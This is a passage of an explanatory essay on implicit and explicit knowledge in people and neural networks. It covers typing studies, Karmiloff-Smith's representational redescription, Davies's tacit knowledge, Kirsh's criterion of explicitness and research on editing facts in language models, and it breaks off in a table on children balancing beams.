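# Implicit and explicit knowledge in learning systems, and how one becomes the other

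## What it means for knowledge to be implicit or explicit

A person or machine can do a task well without being able to state the knowledge the task depends on, apply it to another task or revise it. Psychologists and philosophers call knowledge implicit when it shapes what a system does in a task but is not available to the system's other processes. They call it explicit when it has a form that other processes in the system can use, combine and revise, and at the strongest level report. The distinction grew out of research on people, but it now also applies to artificial neural networks, which learn from examples. Their builders cannot simply look up what the networks have learned.

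Typing shows the gap between implicit and explicit knowledge. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) compared how well people type with how well they can recall where the keys are. A hundred students and local residents took a short typing test, then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a blank keyboard. On average they typed 72 words a minute with 94 percent accuracy but placed only 15 letters correctly, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013). Nobody types that accurately by luck. They must have used knowledge of the letters' positions to type about six characters a second, yet they were unable to write down many of those positions.

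The typists' knowledge was also incomplete and inaccurate when the team tested cued recall and recognition, where a person only has to pick out the right answer, so the time limit and the empty page might explain only some of this. A lack of formal training doesn't seem to explain it either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* describes a comparison of touch typists with people who had picked up their own style. The second group looked at the keys more, and both groups did surprisingly poorly at naming the letters on a standard keyboard.

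The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith wrote in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993) that what a neural network holds in its connections after training is knowledge in the system, but "not yet knowledge to the system" (quoted in Dennett, 1993, *Learning and Labeling*). The contrast was already part of Karmiloff-Smith's account of child development. In a 1986 paper she had proposed a process called representational redescription. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) later summarised it as the process by which information already in a cognitive system becomes explicit knowledge to that system.

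Dennett's example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. A biologist understands the evolutionary reason for this behaviour, but the chick does not, and it cannot separate the reason from the behaviour and put it to another use. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith attributed this limitation to the way such knowledge is interwoven. Its various aspects sit in one structure, so the system cannot operate on one of them separately. For example, someone who types "garden" correctly may be unable to name the key to the left of the G.

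Dennett cautions in an endnote against making implicit knowledge sound too rigid. A trained pianist has drilled only the hands, but will probably learn an organ's pedals faster than a beginner. Rats trained in a maze learn roughly how to get to the food, which is more general than a sequence of leg movements. So some transfer to a new situation does not by itself show that the knowledge has become explicit.

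### Format, access and report

People use "explicit" for three properties. The first, format, is how the system holds the information. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, defines the two main formats. A declarative representation is a static encoding that separate processes can operate on as data. A procedural representation embeds the knowledge in a process, and the system gets at it by running that process. The second property, access, is which other processes in the system can use the information. The third, report, is whether the system can express the information in words or some other sign that outsiders can read.

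Common usage does not separate whether a person can access or report knowledge from whether the knowledge has an explicit format in the system. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, gives the prevailing definition of implicit knowledge as knowledge that nobody can elicit, make directly conscious or articulate. He also points out that the distinction, as cognitive psychologists study it, rests on what a subject can put into language. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, objects to mixing the criteria, because conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control test whether someone knows a thing explicitly, not whether the information has an explicit format inside the system. The visual system, for example, processes a great deal of information that a person can never become conscious of, and Steiner allows that this information may still be explicitly represented.

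A learner can also have one of these properties without another. Thomas and Johnson, in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism*, recount that children learning French correct their own slips with articles, as if monitoring what they say, some time before they can explain why they chose one word over another. These children seem to have access to knowledge they cannot yet report. Dennett describes nearly the reverse case, in which a small child repeats "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" with little idea of what the words mean. The child can say the right words but does not yet have much knowledge to use.

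We cannot tell the format of the typist's knowledge from the scores. They could come from a complete map of the keyboard that only the control of the fingers can use, or from a set of separate finger movements with no map at all. Access is mixed. The process that picks the next word can use the knowledge in one way, to trigger the right keystrokes, while the process that guides a pen over a blank keyboard mostly cannot use it. The typist can get around this by typing the letter and watching where the finger lands, which uses the procedure to obtain the location as a separate fact. As for report, 15 letters out of 26 is a partial success, which a plain yes or no would misdescribe. *Explicitness with psychological ground* offers a view that fits such a case, because it treats explicitness as a matter of degree while keeping a requirement on the structure of the information.

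Researchers disagree about which of these properties changes when knowledge becomes explicit. Karmiloff-Smith holds that the system re-encodes the knowledge in a new format. Carassa and Tirassa reply that her model describes how the system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. Abrahamsen develops a rival account along similar lines, using the example of an imaginary girl called Paloma who draws people by a fixed routine. When asked to draw a man that does not exist, Paloma leaves off a leg. On Karmiloff-Smith's redescription account, she has recoded the routine into separable parts. Abrahamsen instead proposes that she already had a concept of a leg and has gained a process that uses it to find the right place in the old routine.

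Abrahamsen prefers this because it adds new processes and does not need new representations. She also concedes a difficulty. A process of such general use ought to loosen up a child's knowledge in every domain at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith describes change that goes domain by domain. Paloma's drawing is the same on both accounts, so the drawing alone cannot decide between them. Defining explicit knowledge by what other processes can do with it leaves the dispute open, which seems right given the evidence. (Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, a rule that is not written down in the system but corresponds to one internal state behind all the behaviour it covers, falls between the implicit and the explicit.)

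How closely access depends on language is also unsettled. Browne (2019), in *Putting knowledge to work*, treats explicit knowledge as a condition of flexible thinking, and its availability for verbal report as a further connection that needs explaining. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought language was more likely an effect of the capacity to redescribe, which some animals without language might share. Dennett suspects instead that the capacity depends on language. In his view, a word gives the child a label separate from the experience it goes with, and the child can then store the label, compare it and think about it later. On this view, a polar bear deals with snow expertly but cannot consider snow in general. Dennett calls these hunches and says that researchers could test them. If he is right, a system that has never had language will have little explicit knowledge to find. If Clark and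 Karmiloff-Smith are right, such a system's inability to report what it knows is only weak evidence about whether it has explicit knowledge.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network turns a list of numbers, which may encode a picture, a sentence or a problem, into another list that encodes an answer. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the values of the units in the layer before it, multiplies each value by the strength of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum:

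a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming values, the w's and the constant b are weights, and a is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes new activations for each input.

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. For each batch of examples, the training program compares the network's answers with the correct ones, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, specific dataset.

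In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recalls one of his early simulations, in which a network has to predict which side of a balance scale will go down, given loads at various distances along its two arms. The correct rule is to multiply load by distance on each side and compare the results. Nobody writes that rule into the network, and no single connection needs to hold it. Each example shifts many weights slightly, and each weight affects the answers to many examples, so what the network learns about distance tends to end up spread over connections that also carry what it learned about load.

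Abrahamsen considers networks about the best medium for modelling implicit knowledge because of how they merge knowledge. In any procedure, the knowledge is fused with the process that uses it. In a network whose knowledge is spread out, the pieces of knowledge are also fused with one another, and if a simple network stands in for a procedure of several steps, the steps are fused as well. This fusion is why such networks generalise well and keep working after damage, and why their knowledge is so hard to use piece by piece.

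In an ordinary network, each layer passes only activations to the next. Later layers can't inspect the earlier weights, so the knowledge in those weights is expressed only when an input runs through them, much as a typist finds a key by typing it. McClelland suggests that a pattern of activation that specifies another network's weights is a more explicit version of the same knowledge, because networks are best at transforming one pattern into another.

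Abrahamsen was writing about the small networks of 1993, but she noted that several networks in series, each doing one step, keep the steps separate. Current networks have many layers, and some also process their own output. A language model, for example, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by adding one predicted piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of its next input, so the rest of the computation can use whatever is in the text. So knowledge stored in the weights may still be accessible to the rest of the network. Fluent text is not proof that it is, because a model can produce a correct sentence about a rule, as the child by the stove produces a warning, while the computation that does the task uses something else. Researchers therefore also look inside the network, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from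 the network's activations.

### Three questions about such systems

A system can behave coherently without having a theory. A theory here means a connected set of general claims that the system uses to predict, explain and handle new problems, and that it can revise. Behavioural mastery is reliable success on a task, whatever form the underlying knowledge takes. A theory can produce mastery, but so can a large enough collection of habits that happen to be consistent with one another, and the two may look the same on familiar problems.

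Clark and Karmiloff-Smith observed that learning in a standard network ends with implicit representations, while in a child these are the starting point for redescription, which re-encodes knowledge held in a procedure so that other processes can use it. Karmiloff-Smith thought that success, rather than correcting mistakes, drives this process through several levels. Snyder and colleagues had skilled typists take a tutorial on the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently, and then tested their knowledge of both layouts. They found no difference between the keyboard people had used for about 2 hours and the one they had used for about 12 years. Vanderbilt University reports that the 24 typists placed 17 Dvorak letters on average. Years of successful typing had apparently produced no fuller knowledge of the layout, so success cannot be enough to cause redescription.

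The same result fits poorly with the usual theory of skill, in which a learner begins with conscious knowledge of each step and loses it through practice. The researchers concluded that typists never consciously learn the key positions. That conclusion may go a little too far, because the test came after the tutorial, when a brief early memory of the layout could already have faded.

Latent knowledge in a network is information that the network holds internally but that its answers do not show. Elicitation is any method for bringing out this knowledge in a form people can read. Researchers have one advantage over psychologists here, because they can record every activation in a network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a typist. But the psychologists in the typing study could mark the answers because they knew the keyboard layout, while in some of the interesting cases with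 networks, nobody outside the network knows the right answer.

Evidence on these questions comes from philosophical argument, studies of people, simulations, behavioural tests of networks, measurements inside them and attempts to get their knowledge into words. The results can conflict and still all be correct, because they concern different properties. A performance test reveals little about format. A probe can find information in the activations that no process in the network uses. Asking for an explanation tests report, which can fail even when access is good. A simulation shows that a mechanism could produce a pattern of behaviour, but not whether children or typists work that way.

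## Philosophical arguments: when following a rule is knowing it, and when knowledge is a theory

Two systems can follow the same rule even though different things inside them produce the behaviour. Philosophers encountered this problem with language, because people follow rules of grammar that they cannot state. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) recounts how the linguist Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers know these rules tacitly, and how the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour. If a speaker cannot state any of them, it is hard to see what makes one set the right one. Martin Davies answers by looking at what causes the behaviour.

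### Davies's three grades of knowledge

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies distinguishes three grades of knowledge of a rule. The weakest is conformity, which requires only that the system's outputs match the rule. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs without mistakes. It conforms equally to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils could rule out one of these rules, but the other would still describe only the outputs, and nobody would know what in the network produces them.

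The strongest grade is explicit representation, where the system contains a statement of the rule and consults it. An older question-answering program might store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and retrieve it when someone asks. Tacit knowledge is an intermediate grade, where a single component is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule covers.

Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. Two of them are semantic description and causal systematicity. Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something, since a rule of meaning would otherwise have nothing to be about. Causal systematicity requires that when several responses share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism produces them all. Suppose a small network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If it is causally systematic, the same mechanism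 produces "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however the sentence is worded. A network that has memorised each sentence separately gives the same answers without a shared mechanism.

Davies's remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires that all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower share some physical property, such as one active unit, and that this property trigger the right mechanism. He does not mean syntax in the sense of grammar. A lock similarly responds to the shape of a key, not to what the key is for.

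### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans invented a tiny language in 1981 to show how two speakers could behave alike but differ inside. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) describes it in detail. The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means bald, then *Fa* means that John is bald.

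Suppose one speaker, Lena, has memorised the meaning of each of the 100 sentences, so she has 100 separate dispositions. Another speaker, Carol, has 20 states, one for each word. Two of these states combine whenever she understands a sentence, and each state contributes to her response to ten sentences. Lena and Carol give the same answer to every question about the sentences.

Carol and Lena learn different amounts from a new sentence. Suppose someone introduces an eleventh name, *k*, by saying *Fk* when it is obvious that the speaker means Kate is bald. Carol now understands nine more sentences she has never heard, because she can combine *k* with the other nine predicates, while Lena has added only *Fk* to her list. Carol could in principle have learned the original language from ten sentences that together use every word once, as long as she could tell what each word contributed, but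 Lena had to hear all hundred sentences.

Carol and Lena also differ in which sentences they can lose through injury. If an injury destroys Carol's state for *a*, she loses the ten sentences that contain it and keeps the other 90. If it also destroys her state for *F*, she loses 19 in total, because *Fa* belongs to both groups. Lena could lose any ten sentences. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten sentences out of a hundred, and all ten share a word in only 20 of them. If Lena lost ten sentences at random and independently, the chance that they all shared a word would be about 1 in 870 billion.

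Evans thought that such evidence would strongly favour one description of a speaker over the other, and that a good enough account of the brain would decide between them. Wright agrees that the evidence is significant but thinks Evans has the order backwards, because scientists would use patterns of learning and loss to help decide which account of the brain to accept. He also doubts that the evidence supports a theory of meaning. A researcher could describe the causes without claiming anything about what *a* refers to, by listing the meanings of the hundred sentences and adding that one brain state is involved in every response to a sentence containing *a*.

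Wright also noticed that a theory that derives the hundred meanings from the words needs 21 axioms (ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for how they combine), but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states. Evans defines the state for *a* as a disposition to judge correctly any sentence that joins *a* to a predicate the speaker understands, so the ability to combine words is already built into it. The axiom for combining words therefore has no state of its own. Wright would drop the demand for a one-to-one match. He compares the theorist of meaning to someone who writes a program that could get a pigeon home from an unfamiliar place. The pigeon's brain might carry the information in such a program without having a separate state for each line of it.

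Davies found that the pattern of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)*, an essay on a philosophy blog, describes his counterexample. A speaker stores the hundred meanings separately, in a 10 by 10 grid of memory cells that two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If one nutrient flows along the rows and the other down the columns, a single blockage wipes out the meanings of all ten sentences that contain a particular word. The speaker seems to have lost a word, as Carol did, but had only a list like Lena's. The ten meanings disappeared together because their cells shared a nutrient supply, which has nothing to do with what the cells store.

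Davies therefore adds a test of revision. When Carol discovers that *a* refers to Jack and not to John, one change corrects all ten sentences. A blocked nutrient can erase ten entries but cannot rewrite them to be about Jack. The blog essay suggests that someone could probably invent a similar story for revision, because Davies has not explained what makes a state carry information instead of merely having effects. This is a fair point about the definition, but it matters less in practice because a mechanism that imitates Carol in learning, loss and revision together would have to be very contrived.

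### Why tacit knowledge is not belief

Even if Carol passes all these tests, her states are unlike ordinary beliefs. Evans compared such states to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but depending on what else she believes and wants, she could also keep it away from her family, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. The rat's state has only one use, which is to keep the rat from eating the food. Wright says he would start to take seriously the idea that a rat has beliefs if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place. He can't think of any comparable second use for a speaker's unspoken rule about what *a* refers to.

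Stephen Stich introduced the term "subdoxastic" in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs. People usually have no conscious access to these states, which are largely cut off from the rest of their reasoning. Suppose a linguist believes that Chomsky's theory is wrong if speakers follow a certain rule. Even if her own brain uses that rule whenever she talks, she won't conclude that the theory is wrong, because the rule in her language system does not combine with her beliefs about linguistics. If she read in a journal that speakers follow the rule, and believed it, she would draw that conclusion immediately.

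Evans set a stricter standard for thought, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that John is bald must also be able to think that John is happy, or tall, or anything else she has a concept of, and that other people are bald. Carol meets this standard in her thoughts about John, but she may fail it for the rule that *a* refers to John, because she may never have thought about words referring to things. Her 20 states combine freely with one another but not with anything outside the language. Recombination within one task is therefore weak evidence of explicit knowledge. A better test would require her to use the same knowledge for another purpose.

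The blog essay concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge at all, since it has no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. Budding sets that dispute aside and keeps the term, but uses it only for a structure that explains behaviour causally. That seems reasonable as long as nobody takes the term to imply more. Tacit knowledge of a rule gives grounds for predicting what a system will learn, lose and revise, but not for expecting the system to reason with the rule.

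### Explicitness as the cost of access

Whether a system can use information it has depends partly on how much computation that takes. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, makes this the test of explicitness. He requires that the system can access the information in constant time, meaning that the number of steps must not grow with the size of the representation.

The numeral 221, for example, makes it explicit that the number is odd but leaves its prime factors, 13 and 17, implicit. To tell whether a number is odd, we only need to look at its last digit, even if it has a thousand digits. The numeral also contains all the information needed to find the factors, but finding them takes work. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order has to reject 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 before reaching 13. The search may have to go as far as the number's square root, so every two extra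 digits make the range to search about ten times longer.

Writing the number as 13 × 17 makes its factors explicit but makes other properties, such as its size, harder to see. To find out whether it is larger than 2 × 3 × 37, the reader has to multiply (it is smaller by one). The reader's memory also matters, because someone who has learned the factors of 221 can recall them at once. So the same representation can be explicit for one question or reader and implicit for another. If we ignored the work needed to extract information, almost anything would count as explicit. A photograph's pixels, for example, already contain enough information for a capable process to work out who is in the picture.

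When applying Kirsh's criterion to a neural network, the useful measure is how much further computation another process would need to extract a particular piece of information from the activations. The speed of the network's answers doesn't show whether that information is explicit, because a network with a fixed number of layers takes the same number of steps for every input. If a rule affects the output but later layers would need a long calculation to recover the rule itself, it remains implicit for them.

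### When a network's knowledge is a theory

A theory contains many claims, but a system could know many separate rules without having a theory. Paul Churchland set a weak requirement for having one in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). He proposed that a person's theory of the world is the configuration of connection strengths in their brain, and that a network's theory is likewise its weights. The theory of a network with a million weights is then a point in a million-dimensional space, and learning moves that point.

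One of his main examples was a network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of underwater mines from those of rocks. After training, mine echoes produced activations in one region of the network's internal space and rock echoes in another, with typical cases near the middle of each region. Churchland thought this division played the role philosophers had given to general statements, because it grouped cases together and guided how the network treated new ones. He also thought that understanding something consists in activating the right typical pattern. This would explain how people can recognise a situation in a fraction of a second, and how animals and infants can know so much without sentences.

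Taken literally, the proposal implies too many theories. If two units in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights are at a different point in weight space. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and it would be odd to call each arrangement a different theory. Churchland later compared networks by how their activation patterns are arranged, which avoids this problem. More seriously, every trained network has weights, including one that has merely memorised its examples, as Lena did. If weights are enough for a theory, the word no longer distinguishes a theory from a collection of habits.

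Andy Clark was also enthusiastic about neural networks, but he thought a network could master a domain without having any theory that it could use itself. An observer might analyse the sonar network's weights and write out a theory of echoes, but the network could not apply one part of that theory to a different problem. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) reviews Clark's book *Associative Engines*, where Clark calls the lack of separable symbols "the dark side of the deep interpenetration of knowledge and processing". According to Clark, this especially hurts networks on problems that a system must solve as an ordered series of smaller ones.

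Churchland could answer that most people recognise faces very well and cannot separate that knowledge into parts either. But few people would say they have a theory of faces, so the example seems to support Clark. Clark's position also leads to a prediction that Churchland's does not. A network that has a theory in Clark's sense should be able to use part of what it knows on a different task without relearning it.

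Clark also disagreed with Davies about concepts. Davies argued that saying someone grasps a concept implies that a common mechanism lies behind her various uses of it. Clark replied that we only credit her with a skill, which might depend on several unrelated abilities. But then a robot that looks up what to do in a table, with an entry for each of hundreds of millions of situations, might count as having concepts. To exclude such cases, Clark added that anyone who grasps a concept must be able to judge that she applied it wrongly in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich objects that his cat surely can't judge its own past mistakes, though his family would insist that it has concepts. He also says philosophers should investigate what ordinary people mean instead of making pronouncements about it. The cat is a good counterexample for concepts, but Clark's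 condition about mistakes works better for theories, because someone who holds a theory should be able to find it wrong.

If we define a theory as a connected set of general claims that a system can use and revise, that definition suggests five features to test for.

| Mark of a theory | How to test for it | What behaviour alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Vary the cases widely, beyond the training examples | That success is not limited to familiar cases, but not which general claim produces it |
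| Connection between claims | Change one claim and check the answers that depend on it | That answers change together, but not whether they have a common cause |
| Use on new problems | Set a different kind of task that needs the same knowledge | This mark itself, provided that the tester knows what the training contained |
| Explanation | Ask for reasons and check whether they predict further answers | That the system can give a good explanation, but not that the explanation describes what it did |
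| Revision | Give evidence against a claim and test many of its consequences | That the answers change consistently, but not whether one internal change corrected them all |

A large enough table of answers could pass any fixed list of behavioural tests, but such a table would usually be too large to be plausible. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, far too many for any system to store an answer for each. Success on a wide range of new cases is therefore good evidence against pure memorisation, but much weaker evidence against a few dozen rules of thumb that each cover many cases. The dispute over whether students' ideas about physics form a theory centres on this second possibility. Experiments with networks that predict orbits raise the same difficulty, since a network can predict orbits accurately without using the law of gravity.

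Explanation is the mark that is hardest to judge from behaviour, because a system may explain its answer using a different process from the one that solved the problem. A good explanation is stronger evidence when it predicts the system's mistakes as well as its successes, because a textbook account would normally predict only the right answers.

### Whether language models have tacit knowledge

Davies denied that typical neural networks could have even tacit knowledge. He thought they failed the condition of syntactic structure, because the pattern of activation for a word varies with its context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns for coffee, which share no single part that could trigger a common mechanism. Stich describes an extreme case from Clark's book, a network Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence, in which every occurrence of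 a word had its own internal representation. Davies's verdict oddly puts a network that generalises well in the same class as a table of memorised answers.

Budding argues that his condition is too strict for current language models. She discusses transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. An embedding layer first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Budding proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only be close together in this vector space, rather than share an identical property. Their closeness would lead the network to process them similarly.

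This is plausible, but closeness does not guarantee a common mechanism, since a network can learn to treat two neighbouring vectors differently. Budding also gives the embedding layer a larger role than it needs. In a standard model, the word "coffee" starts with the same vector in every sentence, apart from any information about its position, and the context changes it only in later layers. So Davies's strict condition may well hold at the embedding layer for a repeated word. It fails there for paraphrases that share no words, and for these the question is whether their patterns converge in later layers.

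Budding turns for evidence of a common mechanism to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng and colleagues tried to find and change individual facts in a language model. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and recorded its activations. Then they disrupted the activations until the model no longer answered "Paris", and put the original values back one location at a time to see which restored the answer. This method, causal tracing, pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which process the vector at each position separately.

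Meng and colleagues treated part of such a layer as a memory that links keys to values. The key *k* is the pattern that arrives when the model has read "Eiffel Tower", and the value *v* is the pattern that the layer sends on, which carries information such as the tower's location. If the matrix *W* contains the layer's weights, then *Wk* = *v*. To move the tower to Rome, they worked out a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changed the weights as follows:

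W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)uᵀ

Here *u* is a vector chosen so that uᵀk = 1 and its product with other subjects' keys is as close to zero as possible. The new weights map *k* to *v*\* and leave the outputs for most other keys nearly unchanged.

The edits carried over to other wordings. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model generated text saying that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Most unrelated facts stayed the same, although neither result was perfect. Budding compares this with Davies's account, which predicts that changing an item memorised for one prompt should affect only that prompt, while changing a common cause should affect every prompt about the same fact. The results look much more like the effect of changing a common cause, and she calls them compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

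In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues weakened the claim about where the facts are by showing that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had picked out. Budding reports this and accepts that tracing may not reliably find the common cause. The equation suggests why edits can succeed elsewhere. *W′k* equals *v*\* whatever *Wk* was before, so the method can write the Eiffel Tower's new location into a layer that never stored the old one, as long as the tower has a distinctive key in that layer and later layers can still act on the new value. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the original fact was stored.

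Part of Budding's case still holds. If one edit changes the answers to many wordings, those wordings must produce similar enough keys at the edited layer for it to affect them all. This is evidence that the wordings share a property with causal effects, which is close to what Davies required for syntactic structure. It is weaker evidence for causal systematicity, because it shows that the answers have a common cause after the edit but not that they had one before. Evans's test of loss would be more direct. Researchers could disable the supposed common cause and check whether the model can no longer give the tower's location in any wording but keeps its other knowledge.

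Budding is also cautious because the same units may help store several facts, and one fact may be spread over several layers that partly duplicate each other. Wright's looser view would allow for this, since he does not require a separate state for each rule, but such storage fits badly with Davies's idea of a single component. Another reason for caution is that Budding's evidence comes from GPT-J, an early language model, and she only assumes that newer ones are similar.

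Tacit knowledge of single facts would still fall short of a theory, because a theory also needs connections between them. Zhong and colleagues tested such connections in *MQuAKE* (2023). If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The edited models usually recalled the new fact but did very badly on questions that needed it as one step. This may be a fault of the editing methods more than of the models. Ordinary training presents a fact in many contexts, while an edit inserts it at one or a few points in the network, which the model may never have used to work out anything else.

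## Studies of children who go on changing after they succeed

Lena and Carol are imaginary, but Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that real children go through both of their internal states in turn. A child first gets something right with a set of separate habits, like Lena's list, and later gets the same thing right with knowledge whose parts are connected, like Carol's. Karmiloff-Smith's evidence comes mostly from the period in between, when children change how they do something they already do well.

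### The levels and phases of redescription

Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, distinguished four levels at which a child can hold the same piece of knowledge. At the implicit level (I), the knowledge exists only inside a procedure, such as a routine for producing a word in a certain situation. The procedure runs as a whole, and no other process can access its parts. If two procedures share a part, the child has no representation of the overlap.

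At the first explicit level (E1), the child has a second copy of the knowledge, whose parts other processes can compare and link. The copy uses the same code as the original, so spatial knowledge remains spatial. It leaves out some detail, such as exactly how to pronounce a word, but the child can still run the original procedure. She is not conscious of knowledge at E1 and cannot report it. At E2 she has a further copy, which she can be conscious of but cannot necessarily put into words. At E3 she translates the knowledge into an abstract code that all her kinds of knowledge share, which makes it easier to put into words and to connect with what she knows in other forms.

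Karmiloff-Smith said she was speculating about the top two levels. She was more certain that two categories, implicit and explicit, are too few, and that knowledge cannot go directly from the implicit level to the conscious ones.

Knowledge moves from the implicit level to E1 in three phases. One example is the French word *un*, which means both "a" and "one". In phase 1, the child compares her speech with that of adults and adjusts hers until it matches. She ends up with one procedure that produces *un* for "a handkerchief" and another for "one handkerchief", but no process has registered that both produce the same word. In phase 2, she pays less attention to adult speech, while unconscious processes redescribe the two procedures and link them. Keeping the two meanings apart now takes effort, so she marks the difference out loud. She still says *un mouchoir* for "a handkerchief", but for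 "one handkerchief" she says *un de mouchoir*, which adults do not say. In phase 3, she takes account of adult speech again and drops the extra *de*.

Her speech is the same as in phase 1, but she now has one word with two functions instead of two unconnected habits. The knowledge can reach E2 and E3 only after this cycle. The cycle repeats for each part of the language, so a child may be in phase 1 with one word and phase 3 with another. Jean Piaget's theory, which dominated developmental psychology for most of the twentieth century, instead described stages that affect all of a child's thinking at about the same age.

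### Success as the trigger

Karmiloff-Smith took her doctorate in Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, but she disagreed with him about what makes children progress. He held that a child progresses when her way of thinking fails or contradicts itself and she has to find a new balance. Karmiloff-Smith accepted that failure helps children build a procedure in phase 1. But a child who already talks as adults do, and whom everyone understands, has no failure to respond to, so she would stop changing if failure were the only cause. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that repeated success makes a procedure stable, and that this stability sets off redescription.

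She had another reason for doubting that conflict comes first. In phase 1 a child can hold two contradictory representations without trouble, because no process compares them. The child can become sensitive to the conflict between them only after redescription has made their contents accessible, which is too late for the conflict to trigger redescription. The argument is less convincing against failure in general as a trigger, since a child who does well at one task may still be failing at a slightly harder one.

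The evidence on stability is mixed. Butler (2007), in *Evaluating the Utility and Validity of the Representational Redescription Model*, tested children on a balancing task over four sessions and concluded that a stable period before an advance is important. This does not show that stability causes the advance, because any child who is slow to change will look stable beforehand. Butler also found that new kinds of explanation could drive an advance without a change in success. He counts this as support for the model, but Karmiloff-Smith wrote in 1986 that what children say reflects internal change and does not guide it. Butler also summarises a commentary in which Goldin-Meadow and Alibali noted that redescription can occur without mastery. Redescription may therefore not require success, and the typing study already suggested that success is not enough to produce it.

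### Balancing blocks

In 1974 Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder published a study in which children aged 4 to 9 tried to balance wooden blocks on a narrow metal bar. *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) describes three types of block. Some had their weight spread evenly and balanced in the middle, others were visibly heavier at one end, and the rest looked even but had lead hidden inside. A 30-centimetre block weighing 100 grams would balance 5 centimetres from its middle if it had another 50 grams at one end.

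Children of 4 and 5 could balance all the blocks. They slid a block along the bar, letting go and catching it again, until they felt it balance. Children of 6 and 7 did worse. They insisted on placing each block at its geometric centre, and when an uneven block fell off they put it aside as impossible to balance. Children of 8 and 9 succeeded again, and some could explain why care was needed. One said that "sometimes it's heavier on one side".

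A graph of success against age would therefore fall and then rise again, in the shape of a U. The same thing happens with some English verbs. A child who says "went" correctly may later say "goed" or even "wented" before returning to "went". If the early and late successes rested on the same knowledge, the errors in between would be hard to explain. In the blocks study, the errors also had a pattern, because the children had picked up the general idea that things balance in the middle and applied it where it didn't work.

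The 6- and 7-year-olds had not lost their earlier skill. When the researchers asked them to balance the blocks with their eyes shut, they went back to doing it by feel. They also balanced every block when they were building a house with them. Karmiloff-Smith's explanation is that a child consults her conscious belief that blocks balance at the middle when balancing is the goal, but the old procedure runs without interference when balancing is only a step towards building a house.

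This observation led her to warn that a child may fail a direct question about a concept and still use the concept as a means to something else. In one study, children did not consistently say that "the" is a word until age 7 or 8 on some tasks, and not until after 11 on others. Yet five-year-olds listening to a story could repeat "the last sentence" when asked, so they must have had some knowledge of what a sentence is.

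The belief of the 6- and 7-year-olds resembles a theory in that it is general and they use it to predict where a block will balance. But it is a single claim, and they protect it by rejecting the blocks that contradict it. The older children come closer to having a theory, because they can say when the rule fails and change what they do.

Later studies did not find such a clear curve. Spensley repeated the experiment and saw the expected rigidity in some children, but behaviour varied more than the model predicted. Children of all ages preferred to try the middle first, which makes the youngest group look less different from the next one. Horst and colleagues (2005), whose study Butler reviews, gave even and uneven beams to children aged 4, 5, 6 and 8 and found fairly steady improvement with age and no dip.

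Butler replies that the curve is about what a child can put into words, which Horst and colleagues did not record. He relies on a scheme that Karen Pine and colleagues devised for beams with wooden blocks at either end. The scheme assigns each child a level based on which beams she balances and how she explains the result.

| Level | Even beams | Uneven beams | Explanation |
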